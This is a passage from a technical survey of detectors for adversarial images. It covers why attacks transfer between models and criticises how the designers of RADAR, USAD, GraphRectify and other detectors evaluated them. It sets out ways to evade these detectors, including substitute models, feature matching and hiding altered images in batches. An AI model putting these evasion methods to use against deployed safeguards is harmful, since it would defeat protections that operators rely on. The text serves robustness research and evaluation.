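A test on object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, gave results closer to those from 2017. The defence in *ADC* (2021) uses a set of auto-encoders to check whether each object fits its surroundings. The attacker trained both an object detector and the auto-encoders on one collection of photographs, while the defender trained on another. The altered images passed the real consistency check about as often as in an attack with full knowledge, but fooled the real object detector slightly less often. This again suggests that an attacker who has the real classifier has an easier job.

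Other papers report black-box or grey-box results in which the attacker never copies the detector, so they don't measure how often examples built on a substitute detector pass the real one. *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021) tested its detector on examples built on two substitute classifiers. On MNIST, the detector caught PGD examples much more often than when the attack used the real classifier. On CIFAR-10, it caught PGD examples less often but Carlini-Wagner examples more often. Transferred examples are therefore not reliably easier to detect, even when they aren't designed to evade the detector.

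*USAD* (2026) ran a similar test on a detector that judges images in batches. It built examples on four networks, including one with a quite different architecture, and reports strong detection for all of them. The attackers in that test knew less than a zero-knowledge attacker, who has the real classifier. The "gray-box" test in *Be Your Own Neighborhood* is a zero-knowledge test, because the attacker has the classifier but does not know how the detector works.

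Recent work on detectors tends to focus on the worst case, in which the attacker has full access to the detector, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) do in *Learning to Verify*. When a detector fails against such attackers, often no one has measured how much protection secrecy would give. The broadest recent measurements come from research on faked media, where *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* tested 3,540 pairs of source and target for each attack and found that hiding the model and its training data does not establish robustness.

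## Why do adversarial examples transfer, and what weakens transfer?

A substitute is useful only because an image that fools one network often fools another with different parameters. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and most of them could be true at once. Nearly all the experiments behind these explanations used classifiers, so applying them to detectors requires separate evidence.

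### Networks trained on separate halves of MNIST

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran a similar split-data test on classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, years before the one on detectors. They divided the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, then trained a small and a larger network on the first half and another small network on the second. For each network, they made adversarial examples with as little distortion as possible and tested them on the other two. They then repeated the test after enlarging each perturbation without changing its direction. The table shows how often the tested network gave a wrong label.

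| Examples built on | Tested on | Minimal distortion | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, first half | Larger network, first half | 26.2% | 98% |
| Larger network, first half | Small network, first half | 6.25% | 96% |
| Small network, first half | Small network, second half | 5.9% | 43% |
| Larger network, first half | Small network, second half | 5.1% | 22% |
| Small network, second half | Small network, first half | 8.2% | 27% |
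| Small network, second half | Larger network, first half | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | Any of the three | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

Stretching the examples raised their average $L_2$ distance from about 1.7 to 2.8. (Szegedy and colleagues call this an increase of 40%, but by their own figures it is about two thirds.) Random noise of the same size did almost nothing, so transfer depends on the direction of the change. Minimal examples fail to transfer because they stop right at the first network's boundary. Examples transferred much better between networks trained on the same images, but even when the training sets had no images in common, up to half of the stretched examples fooled the second network.

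### Directions that several networks share

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) suggests that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. Such a classifier learns similar pixel weights whichever sample of the data it trains on. A small change that goes against those weights would fool every network that resembles the classifier. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't explain all the mistakes networks share.

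Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted the separate directions that fool a network. If a step must have at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the effect of an equally long step along the gradient, at most $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions qualify. Only the gradient direction qualifies when $\alpha$ is 1, but four directions do at 0.5 and 44 at 0.15. An image that is easy to attack needs only a small fraction of the effect, so it has many adversarial directions, and two networks are more likely to share some of them.

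With perturbations limited to an $L_2$ norm of 5, an average of 44.28 directions per image fooled the first of two fully connected MNIST networks, and 24.87 of these also fooled the second. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, 2.24 out of 15.18.

They also measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries. Moving from a test image in an adversarial direction, they reached the first network's boundary at an average distance of 1.64, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from it. This would explain why stretching a perturbation works so well. When the second network had been adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, which an attacker allowed perturbations of up to 5 can still cross easily.

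Accurate but fragile models can have different weaknesses. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues trained a linear model and a quadratic one, which also uses products of pairs of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. More than 60% of adversarial examples at a distance of 4 from the original images transferred between the models. They then altered two central pixels in every image to have opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The quadratic model learned to rely on this pattern, which a linear model cannot use. Both models were still easy to fool, but examples built on one no longer worked on the other because the two had learned different cues.

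### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks with different designs and different training images learn the same cues because the cues are in the data. They call any number computed from an image a feature. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to match the label, meaning that the average of $y\,f(x)$ is above zero. It is non-robust if small adversarial changes to the image can bring that average to zero or below. A faint texture that appears mostly in photographs of cats could be both useful and non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using such a texture, even if people never notice it.

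To test this, they slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary classifier gave it a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that plainly shows a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The visible content of the training images was unrelated to their labels, so the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations, and what it learned helped it classify ordinary images.

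A harder version gave every class a fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled as cats. The visible content now consistently matched the wrong label, but the new network still got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether this explains transfer by training five architectures on images altered to fool one particular network. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by that network's adversarial examples. This is what the explanation predicts, though five architectures is a small sample. The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built some that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them.

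*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. It uses this overlap to make targeted examples that transfer well.

More recently, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, proposed a mechanism inside the network. A layer often has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions for different concepts then overlap, an arrangement known as superposition, and evidence for one concept slightly raises or lowers others. In one toy network, seven classes share a two-dimensional layer, like seven arrows in a plane. If $v_i$ is the arrow for class $i$, the best attack from class $s$ to class $t$ changes the inputs for class $i$ in proportion to

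$$v_i\cdot(v_t - v_s).$$

An attack therefore depends on how the arrows are arranged. When the inputs in the training data were independent of each other, networks trained from different random parameters had different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, the networks had nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

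Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output also had similar patterns of overlap across random starts, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but they don't claim it is the only cause.

For adversarial examples to transfer, two networks' internal representations have to match only up to a rotation. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function but whose internal representations are rotated relative to each other. Any change to the pixels affects both networks equally, while a change made directly to one network's internal values will usually fail when applied to the other's. An attacker's substitute network therefore has to respond to pixels as the target does, but it doesn't have to represent them the same way.

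### Gradient size, alignment and variance

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned transfer into something that can be measured. Let $\hat\ell$ be the attack loss computed on the substitute and $\ell$ the same loss computed on the target. The attacker takes a step of length $\varepsilon$ against the substitute's gradient. To first order, the target's loss changes by

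$$\Delta \ell \approx -\varepsilon\, R\,\|\nabla \ell\|, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla\hat\ell\cdot\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|\,\|\nabla\ell\|}.$$

The alignment $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The paper uses a loss that the attacker increases, but this does not affect $R$.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the substitute's gradient is $(1, 0)$, and the target's is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. Then $R = 3/5 = 0.6$. A step of length 0.1 against the substitute's gradient lowers the target's loss by 0.3, while a direct attack on the target would lower it by 0.5. To lower it by 0.5 using the substitute's gradient, the attacker needs a step of length 0.167. In this approximation, working from a substitute multiplies the necessary distortion by $1/R$.

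The formula has two factors besides the step length. The size of the target's gradient determines how fragile the target is to any attack, and the alignment determines how much of that fragility the attacker can exploit through the substitute. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the substitute's loss at a given image varies when the attacker trains the substitute on different samples. If an image has losses of −1.1, −1.0 and −0.9 on three such substitutes, it will probably work on a fourth. If the losses are −4, 0 and 1, the average is the same, but the low loss on the first substitute may come from a quirk of its training data.

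They tested this on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for the target and 5,900 others for the substitute. For each type of classifier, they compared a version with strong regularisation, which favours simpler functions, to one with little or none. Strongly regularised targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Strongly regularised substitutes produced examples that transferred better on average, because their losses varied less. Alignment correlated with how close the transfer attack came to a direct one.

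*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) found that adjusting a substitute model so that its outputs agreed better with another model's made its loss surface smoother, and that its adversarial examples transferred better.

Gradient alignment at the natural image can't fully explain transfer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that different large image classifiers have almost perpendicular gradients, even though their decision boundaries line up well. If $R$ were 0.02, for instance, the formula would require 50 times the distortion of a direct attack, but transferable examples on CIFAR-10 need only about four times. Attacks take many steps, and the gradients at the first step may be a poor guide to where the search ends up.

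### Do the explanations apply to detectors?

Demontis and colleagues also attacked classifiers that flag malicious Android apps, using a threshold with a 0.5% false positive rate, and their main findings held. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* compared 60 detectors and found that a standard set of attacks succeeded 22 percentage points more often when the source and target had the same architecture. For a Carlini-Wagner attack averaged over small random shifts, rotations and noise, sharing the same kind of pretraining added 21 points and sharing the same training data added 19.

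This fits the idea that similar data and designs produce similar weaknesses. But malware and deepfake detectors are ordinary two-class classifiers that detect malicious code or faked faces, not traces of an adversarial attack.

None of these studies measured gradient alignment between two detectors of adversarial examples, or repeated the relabelling experiment on them. The best evidence is the transfer results of Carlini and Wagner, and the explanation probably differs from detector to detector. Two copies of Metzen's detection network, trained on different images, learned to recognise the same attack on the same type of classifier. They could well have picked up the same fragile cues, which would explain why 84% of even low-confidence examples transferred. This result does not show what would happen if the defender trained on examples from an attack that the attacker had not guessed.

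Kernel density estimation needs no shared fragile features, because the attacker can estimate its score from other images.

The explanations therefore plausibly apply to a detector trained on different data from the same source, as long as the attacker copies the detector's design and training method. For other detectors, they are at most a reasonable guess. Copying the method is not always enough, since the patch detector let through only 15% of examples built on a substitute.

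### Why better transfer costs more distortion

The simplest way to improve transfer is to raise the confidence margin $\kappa$, which makes the attack continue past the substitute's boundary in case the target's boundary is further out. The average gap in the MNIST measurements is only 0.32, but the gap varies between images. An attacker who wants 98% of the images to transfer, rather than half, has to allow for nearly the widest gap.

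Attacking several substitutes at once improves the direction instead. Suppose the attacker has $K$ substitutes, all the gradients have the same length, and the cosine between any two models, including the target, is $\rho$. If the attacker follows the average of the $K$ gradients, the alignment with the target is

$$R_K = \frac{\rho\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{1+(K-1)\rho}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.25$, one substitute gives an alignment of 0.25, so by the $1/R$ rule the attacker needs 4 times the distortion of a direct attack. Four substitutes raise the alignment to 0.38 and reduce the distortion to 2.6 times, and 32 substitutes give 0.48 and 2.1 times. Adding substitutes never raises the alignment above $\sqrt\rho$, here 0.5, because some of the target's behavior is unique to it and can't be learned from substitutes. A transfer attack therefore needs more distortion than a direct one even with unlimited substitutes.

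Fooling several substitute models at once always takes at least as much distortion as fooling only one of them. Demontis and colleagues found that examples built on smoother, strongly regularised substitutes transferred better but needed larger, more visible changes.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024), a review of 164 attacks, describes several other methods meant to keep an attack from fitting one substitute too closely. Attackers can randomly transform the image during the search, average gradients over successive steps, or target the substitute's internal features instead of its output.

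### What secrecy protects

Keeping the training data private helps little if attackers can collect similar data. Demontis and colleagues cut the substitute's training set to 20%, or about 1,180 digits, and never queried the target. Adversarial examples made on the better substitutes still transferred almost as well as before. Harder tasks seem to need more data. In tests by Mahmood and colleagues, transfer dropped sharply when the attacker had 500 CIFAR-10 images.

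Keeping the architecture secret also offers only limited protection. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between related designs, such as a small and a large vision transformer, so an attacker who guesses the right family may not need the exact model.

The deepfake study tested both kinds of secrecy together. Its two attacks succeeded 7.21% and 19.52% of the time when averaged over all substitutes, including those similar to the target. The researchers then excluded every substitute that had the target's architecture or was trained on all of the target's faked images. For 64.48% of images, at least one remaining substitute, with either attack, produced a version that fooled the target.

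That figure is an upper estimate for a real attacker because, under the study's rules, each target had 30 or 40 eligible substitutes, which gave the attacker 60 or 80 versions of each image to try. Someone who can submit an image only once would have to guess which version to send. The lower figures describe an attacker who picks one substitute at random, which is a poor strategy.

Adversarial training shrinks a network's gradients, but it can also make networks more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of the input different classifiers are sensitive to, and found that the similarity was near zero between ordinary networks but consistently positive between adversarially trained ones. Between adversarially trained networks, plain PGD transferred about as well as an attack designed for transfer. *Defense That Attacks* also found this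 shared weakness. It found that adversarially trained networks make better substitutes in general, but the 2026 paper found only weak transfer from them to ordinary networks. Either way, a defender who uses adversarial training should expect attackers to train their substitutes in the same way.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude from their survey that information about the model is the most important knowledge an attacker can have. They rank pieces of knowledge by whether one can be computed from another. Logits, for example, rank at least as high as labels because an attacker can compute the label from the logits. Training data and the training process are in separate categories from model information, but they can largely make up for not having the model because an attacker can use them to build a good substitute. Transfer attacks with that information performed nearly as well as attacks with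 full access.

For a detector, this suggests that keeping the defender's parameters secret gives little protection if the training recipe and similar data are public. However, the survey covers attacks on classifiers, and the published attacks it compares may not make the best use of what the attacker knows. For example, Suya, Suri and colleagues improved on the best attacks for a setting in which the attacker sees the scores of the top few classes, but attacks that use only the label still did better, probably because researchers had put less work into using the scores.

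### Randomness as a defence

After studying ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction, because the dropout test had made a perfect-knowledge attack nearly as hard as a transfer attack. They added that a randomised defence might be able to detect adversarial examples if someone found a way to eliminate transfer. An image that fooled some random versions of the network would then fail on others, and the disagreement between versions would expose it.

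The first part of the argument fits the MNIST results, where an attacker without the network needed only 15% more distortion. But making an attack as hard as a transfer attack helps only if transfer attacks are hard, and on CIFAR-10 their changes to the images were still invisible.

The second part depends on whether random versions of a network can have different weaknesses. Dropout versions share the same trained weights, so their gradients are probably better aligned than those of separately trained networks. In the formula for several substitutes, the defender wants $\rho$ to be zero, because the attacker then learns nothing about the next version by averaging. But all the versions have to label natural images correctly, and they learn from the same data. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, they will tend to rely on the same fragile features. Models avoided this in the experiment with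 3s and 7s, but only after someone had planted a second cue in the images. MagNet's auto-encoders were trained to differ from each other, but adversarial examples built on 32 copies still evaded the defense.

Even without transfer, a small set of versions would not stop an attacker who knows them all. If fooling each of $N$ versions takes a change of length $d$, and these changes are perpendicular, changing one image to fool all the versions takes a change of length $d\sqrt{N}$. If $d$ is 0.169, as for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it would take about 42 versions to reach 1.1, a distortion that Carlini and Wagner could not see. This assumes that the changes don't interfere with each other, which is only roughly true. The defender would need many more versions, or fresh randomness that the attacker cannot list in advance.

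If the detector makes new random choices for each submission, the attacker can also retry the same image. An image with a 10% chance of getting past the detector has a 65% chance of getting past at least once in ten tries, unless the operator limits repeated attempts.

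## Do newer detectors hold against an attacker who knows them?

When designers report that their own attack on a new detector failed, readers can often tell from the published numbers whether the attack was weak, without writing a better one.

### Signs of a weak attack

An attack with no limit on distortion should succeed on every image, because the attacker could, for example, replace a photograph of a cat with a natural photograph of a dog that the detector accepts. If such an attack fails on some images, it has missed solutions that exist.

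An attack's success rate should never fall when the distortion limit rises, because every altered image within a limit of 8 out of 255 also lies within a limit of 16. If an attack succeeds on 20% of images at the lower limit and on 5% at the higher one, at least 20% are vulnerable at the higher limit, and the attack missed most of them.

A detector-aware attack that does no better than an unaware one probably has a badly designed loss. Extra steps should not lower an attack's success rate, as long as it keeps the best image it has found. If the success rate is still rising when the search stops, a longer search would probably raise it further.

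*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes a detector for speech recognition. The detector transcribes a whole recording, then transcribes the first part alone and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. The two nearly match for natural speech. An adversarial recording might produce "open the front door" when transcribed whole, but its first half might produce "hope in there", because the attacker tuned the recording to be transcribed only as a whole.

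Yang and colleagues reported that the detector resisted the detector-aware attacks they tried. But an attacker with no distortion limit can always beat it by submitting a recording of someone saying the target sentence. Tramèr and colleagues, who tested this detector among thirteen defences, beat it by making the attack account for both transcripts. The median distortion rose only from 41 to 46.

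### Success at a fixed false positive rate

A stricter threshold stops more attacks, so attack success rates can be compared only at the same false positive rate, such as the 5% that Bryniarski and colleagues used.

Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen natural one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

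Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at a usable threshold. Suppose one detector scores 80% of adversarial images above every natural image and the other 20% below every natural image. Its AUC is 0.8, and it catches 80% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose another detector scores every adversarial image above exactly 80% of natural images. Its AUC is also 0.8, but it catches no attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The AUC calculation may also include altered images that the classifier still labels correctly, which are no use to an attacker.

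### Detectors trained on attacks against themselves

Training a detector on attacks against itself has had mixed results. It helped the detectors of Metzen et al. and Yin et al., but did very little for the logit detector of Hosseini et al.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, reported far better results with a method called RADAR. Their detector is an ordinary image network that takes the pixels as input and has two outputs, "natural" and "adversarial". It runs alongside an unmodified classifier. They first trained six such detectors on natural images and ordinary PGD examples, and all six separated new PGD examples from natural images perfectly.

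Detector-aware attacks defeated most of the newer detectors. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, every detector's AUC rounded to 0.00, meaning that the detectors nearly always scored adversarial images as more natural than natural ones. At a 5% false positive rate, the orthogonal attack succeeded on an average of 84% of CIFAR-10 images and the selective attack on 85%. Both succeeded at least 98% of the time on ImageNet and on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos.

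RADAR then trains each detector for another 20 passes through the data. For every batch of natural images, it runs orthogonal descent against the current detector and trains on the natural and altered images together. The attack tries to increase

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(x', y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}(x', \text{adversarial}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's cross-entropy for the true label and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's cross-entropy for the verdict "adversarial". Selective and orthogonal descent replace the plain sum with their own rules for switching between the two goals. After this training, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 1% for the orthogonal attack and 2% for the selective one. On the other two data sets it was zero when rounded. The distortion limit was 16 out of 255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and the attacks ran for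 100 steps.

These attacks are better chosen than most, but Lapid and colleagues found that the success rate generally fell as the distortion limit rose, which is one of the clearest signs of a weak attack. Across the limits they tried on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the orthogonal attack succeeded up to 17% of the time, but at 16 out of 255 it never succeeded more than 5% of the time against any of the retrained detectors. The higher rates came at smaller limits, and any change allowed under a smaller limit is also allowed at 16 out of 255, so at least one detector is considerably easier to fool at that limit than the reported figure suggests.

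The comparison with older detectors has the same problem: RADAR's robust accuracy under the orthogonal attack rose from 99.2% at a limit of 0.01 to 99.8% at the larger limit of 8/255. ContraNet, a 2022 detector in the same comparison, fell from 93.7% to 89.8%, as expected. Counting an image as broken if the attack succeeds at any limit up to the stated one would remove the increase.

They also plotted the attack's loss on 20 images from each data set. Before the extra training, the loss dropped to zero within a few steps. Afterwards, it levelled off at values orders of magnitude higher, which they take as a sign of robustness. But the loss also levels off when the attack's steps are too coarse or its gradient is poor, and there are reasons to suspect both here.

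The step size was 0.03 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, almost half the distortion limit. Mądry and colleagues used a quarter of the limit on CIFAR-10 and a thirtieth on MNIST. Large steps make it hard for an attack to settle into a small region that the detector accepts.

The loss as printed also has a weakness. It uses the cross-entropy for the verdict "adversarial", which, like a loss built on probabilities, is almost flat on images that the detector confidently rejects. Lowering the cross-entropy for the verdict "natural" serves the same goal, and its slope on those images is close to 1. The plotted losses fell towards zero when the attack worked, so the code may already use this second form.

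The printed rule for orthogonal descent also repeats the error in Bryniarski and colleagues' paper, so the steps are not orthogonal if the code follows it. This error alone cannot explain the result, because the selective attack does not use that rule and did about equally badly.

RADAR probably makes detectors harder to attack, but these experiments do not show by how much. A robust accuracy of 99.8% is also hard to reconcile with a theoretical link between robust detectors and robust classifiers. Lapid and colleagues report unchanged accuracy on natural images because the classifier stays the same, but this does not count the natural images that the detector rejects. With a 5% false positive rate for both correctly and incorrectly classified images, a classifier with 92.4% accuracy would leave only 87.8% of natural images both accepted and correctly labelled.

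### When the number of steps changes the answer

Detectors that judge a batch of images together have an apparent advantage, because small irregularities add up. The detector in *USAD* compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of natural ones, using features from the classifier's last hidden layer. One of its two statistics measures how widely the features spread. If $k$ is a similarity between two images' features that equals 1 when they are identical, the spread of a set is

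$$V = 1 - \text{average of } k \text{ over all pairs of different images},$$

and the statistic is the squared difference between the two sets' spreads. If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference set and 0.8 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.2 and the statistic is 0.04.

To compute the other statistic, USAD adds random noise to each image 200 times, records how the image's features vary together, and compares these patterns between the two sets. It then combines the two statistics and sets its threshold by shuffling images between the sets, so that it rejects at most 5% of natural batches.

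The researchers' main detector-aware attack raises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(x'_i, y_i) - T(X, X'),$$

where $X$ is the reference set, $X'$ the altered batch and $T$ the detector's statistic. The first part is a sum over images, and the second is a single number for the whole batch. No weight balances them. At a distortion limit of 4 out of 255 on CIFAR-10, USAD caught 81.8% of batches of ten and every batch of 50. Without the noise statistic, the spread statistic caught 18.6% and 61.4%.

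However, they ran iterative attacks for only five steps, each a fifth of the distortion limit. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the limit only if all five steps go in the same direction, so the attack can't make up for a step in the wrong direction.

An appendix to *USAD* describes a second attack, designed to keep $L_2$ distortion small, which ran for 200 steps using the Carlini-Wagner loss with an added detector term. USAD caught only 44.8% of batches of 50, compared with 100% for the five-step attack. The mean distortion was 0.072, about a twelfth of the largest $L_2$ distance that a limit of 4/255 allows on CIFAR-10. The researchers fixed both weights in the loss in advance rather than tuning them, so the detection rate against a tuned attack may well be lower.

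The two attacks differ in distortion as well as in the number of steps. Tiny changes are hard for USAD to detect even when the attacker ignores it. In another test, it caught only 52.8% of batches from an unaware attack limited to changes of 1/255. The low distortion may therefore explain much of the drop. Whatever the cause, the attacker still gets the wrong label, and the result contradicts the claim that larger batches reliably expose detector-aware attacks.

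An attacker can also hide adversarial images among natural ones, which requires no gradient. Against ordinary PGD at 8/255, USAD rejected 65% of batches of 50 when a tenth of the images were adversarial. With one adversarial image in the batch, it rejected 5%, which is its false positive rate. Even with batches of 1,000, it rejected only 11.1% when 2% of the images were adversarial.

Nobody appears to have tried feature matching on USAD. The spread statistic depends only on the classifier's hidden features, so an attacker could make the spread look natural by matching each altered image's features to those of a different natural image. To fool the noise statistic, the attacker would also have to match features on noisy copies, as Tramèr and colleagues did to defeat the noise test of Roth and colleagues. A test with five steps of a general attack is little evidence of how well USAD would resist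 feature matching.

More steps can also make an attack look worse. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts an existing detector to a new classifier without retraining it from scratch. The detector reads four layers of the classifier and compresses each into a list of 128 numbers. It then updates each list with information from the others, according to how similar they are, and computes a score from the result. For a new classifier, it also runs the old classifier on the same image and uses the lists from the old classifier to make small corrections to the new ones.

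Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector with four attacks that target it and the classifier together, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The results below are averages over three data sets, three changes of classifier and five amounts of training data.

| Attack | Steps | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 40 | 0.885 |
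| PGD variant that adapts its step size | 100 | 0.912 |

The one-step attack evaded the detector best and the 100-step attack worst, even though the 100-step attack could have stopped after that same single step. Perhaps more of the one-step images failed to fool the classifier, which may have made them look more natural. The classifier still labelled about 9% of images correctly across all four attacks, so at most about 36% of the one-step images can have failed to fool it. The published figures do not separate these images from the successful ones.

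The detector is not especially strong even against these attacks. Its accuracy at a fixed threshold was 70.8%. If natural and adversarial images counted equally toward that figure, the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to about 58%. In the comparison the experiments were designed to make, the detector did outperform one trained from scratch on the new classifier, with an average AUC of 0.877 against 0.840.

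### The wrong weights and the wrong goal

The attacks on GraphRectify probably got worse with more steps because of how their loss combines two goals, a high cross-entropy for the true label and a low cross-entropy for the verdict "natural". Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave both goals a weight of 1 in every experiment.

Suppose the classifier already scores a wrong label 5 logits above the correct one, and the detector's logit for "adversarial" is −2, above its rejection threshold of −3. With two classes, the classifier's part of the loss has a slope of about 0.99 per logit, and the detector's part has a slope of about 0.12. The attack therefore gives about eight times as much weight to changing a label that is already wrong as to evading the detector, which still rejects the image. Bryniarski and colleagues described this waste of perturbation, and extra steps can make it worse. Selective or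 orthogonal descent would avoid most of it, but the paper uses neither.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, did vary the weight in the attack on their own detector. It is meant for the cameras of self-driving cars and compares the outputs of two networks. One draws a box around each object, and the other traces its outline. An object counts as consistent if both networks find it in nearly the same place and give it the same label. If $a$ is the share of boxes that are consistent and $b$ the share of outlines, the score is

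$$C = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

For example, with ten boxes, eight outlines and six matches, $a$ is 0.6, $b$ is 0.75 and $C$ is 0.67. The detector rejects images with a low score.

Each attack targeted one network at a time on 1,000 street scenes, using 40 steps of PGD at 16 out of 255. The AUC was above 0.85 for all 30 pairs of networks and 0.999 for the best pairs, which surprisingly combined networks with similar designs. The attack transferred from one network to the other, but the two networks detected different numbers and kinds of false objects.

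For these attacks, the AUC rose with the distortion limit. Here that is not a sign of a weak attack, because the attacker was trying only to cause errors and had no reason to keep the networks consistent. A detector-aware attack needs a term for consistency, and Chen and colleagues used

$$\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + (1-\beta)\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{box}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{outline}}),$$

which the attack increases. The first term is the cosine similarity between the two networks' lists of candidate objects, and the other two are the networks' own losses.

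In one comparison, the average score was 0.91 for natural images, 0.34 for an attack on both networks without the consistency term, and 0.52 for the detector-aware attack. The detector's AUC fell as $\beta$ increased, reaching 0.95 at $\beta = 0.995$, where consistency has 199 times the weight of the other two losses. Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence works against detector-aware attacks, although they see room to improve their loss. Since increasing the weight helped the attacker throughout the range they report, they should have kept increasing it until it stopped helping.

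The loss also has a weakness that a better weight would not fix. It measures the similarity of candidate lists, while the detector counts matching objects in the final output. The similarity could rise without adding a match, so the loss is inconsistent in the sense that Tramèr and colleagues use.

Second, the attack tries to cause as many errors as possible, which gives the networks many chances to disagree. A real attacker might want only one pedestrian to disappear. Suppose both networks find the same ten objects, and the attack removes the same pedestrian from both outputs without changing the other nine. The remaining objects all match, so $C$ is still 1 and the detector misses the attack. Such an attack may be difficult within a small distortion limit, but it is a much more relevant test than one that destroys the whole output.

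### A detector for patches

Adversarial patches follow different rules, because the attacker may change a small area as much as they like. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, note that many patch detectors look for unusually strong activity above one fixed threshold, and that an attacker can design a patch to stay on the right side of it. SpaNN uses a whole range of thresholds instead:

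1. It adds up the outputs of the classifier's first convolutional layer into a single map of activity.
2. For each threshold, it marks the positions whose activity is at least that fraction of the map's maximum.
3. It groups neighbouring marked positions into clusters, and records the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, and the average and spread of the distances within them.
4. A small neural network looks at how these four numbers change from threshold to threshold and decides whether the image contains a patch.

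Byrd Victorica and colleagues report detection accuracy of at least 96.64% for image classification and 86.13% for object detection, regardless of how many patches the image contains. They argue that not relying on a single threshold also makes the detector robust to attackers who know it.

The marking and clustering steps give an attacker no useful gradient. But an attacker could replace them with a smooth approximation, as was done for the pixel counts in steganalysis, and might not even need to. The detector computes its four numbers from the activity map alone, so a patch that leaves the map close to its natural state will hardly change them. The map adds up many channels, so different patterns can produce the same total. It would take an experiment to show whether any of those patterns also fools the classifier.

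### What the designers tested

The table compares the four detectors of small, image-wide changes.

| Detector | Distortion limit | Result of the detector-aware attack | Did they search for good weights? | Selective or orthogonal descent? | Attack built on a substitute detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR (Lapid and colleagues) | 16/255 | 1% to 2% success on CIFAR-10 at 5% false positives | not needed with these attacks | both | no |
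| USAD (*USAD*) | 4/255 with 5 steps; small $L_2$ distance with 200 | caught 100% and 44.8% of batches of 50, at 5% false positives | no | no | no |
| Two-network check (Chen and colleagues) | 16/255 in the main tests | AUC of 0.95 | yes, but only up to 0.995 | no | no |
| GraphRectify (Vashagh and Razavi-Far) | 8/255 | average AUC of 0.877 | no | no | no |

RADAR was tested with the best-chosen attacks and has the strongest results, but the attacks succeed less often as the perturbation limit grows, when they should succeed more often. USAD's detection rate fell by more than half when its designers ran a longer attack. The tests of the other two detectors don't show how many attacks would get through at a fixed false positive rate.

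None of the four was tested with a substitute detector. Lapid and colleagues tested their detectors on attacks that used a different classifier, and the AUC was usually 0.99 or higher. But these tests do not show what happens when the attacker lacks the detector.

No outside team appears to have published an attack on any of the four detectors. That matters because outsiders found the flaws in Honeypot, the noise test and most of the other detectors that had survived their designers' own attacks.

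### Attacks written by AI agents

Attacking a new detector used to take an expert's time, which is one reason many detectors never get an independent test. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate this work, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

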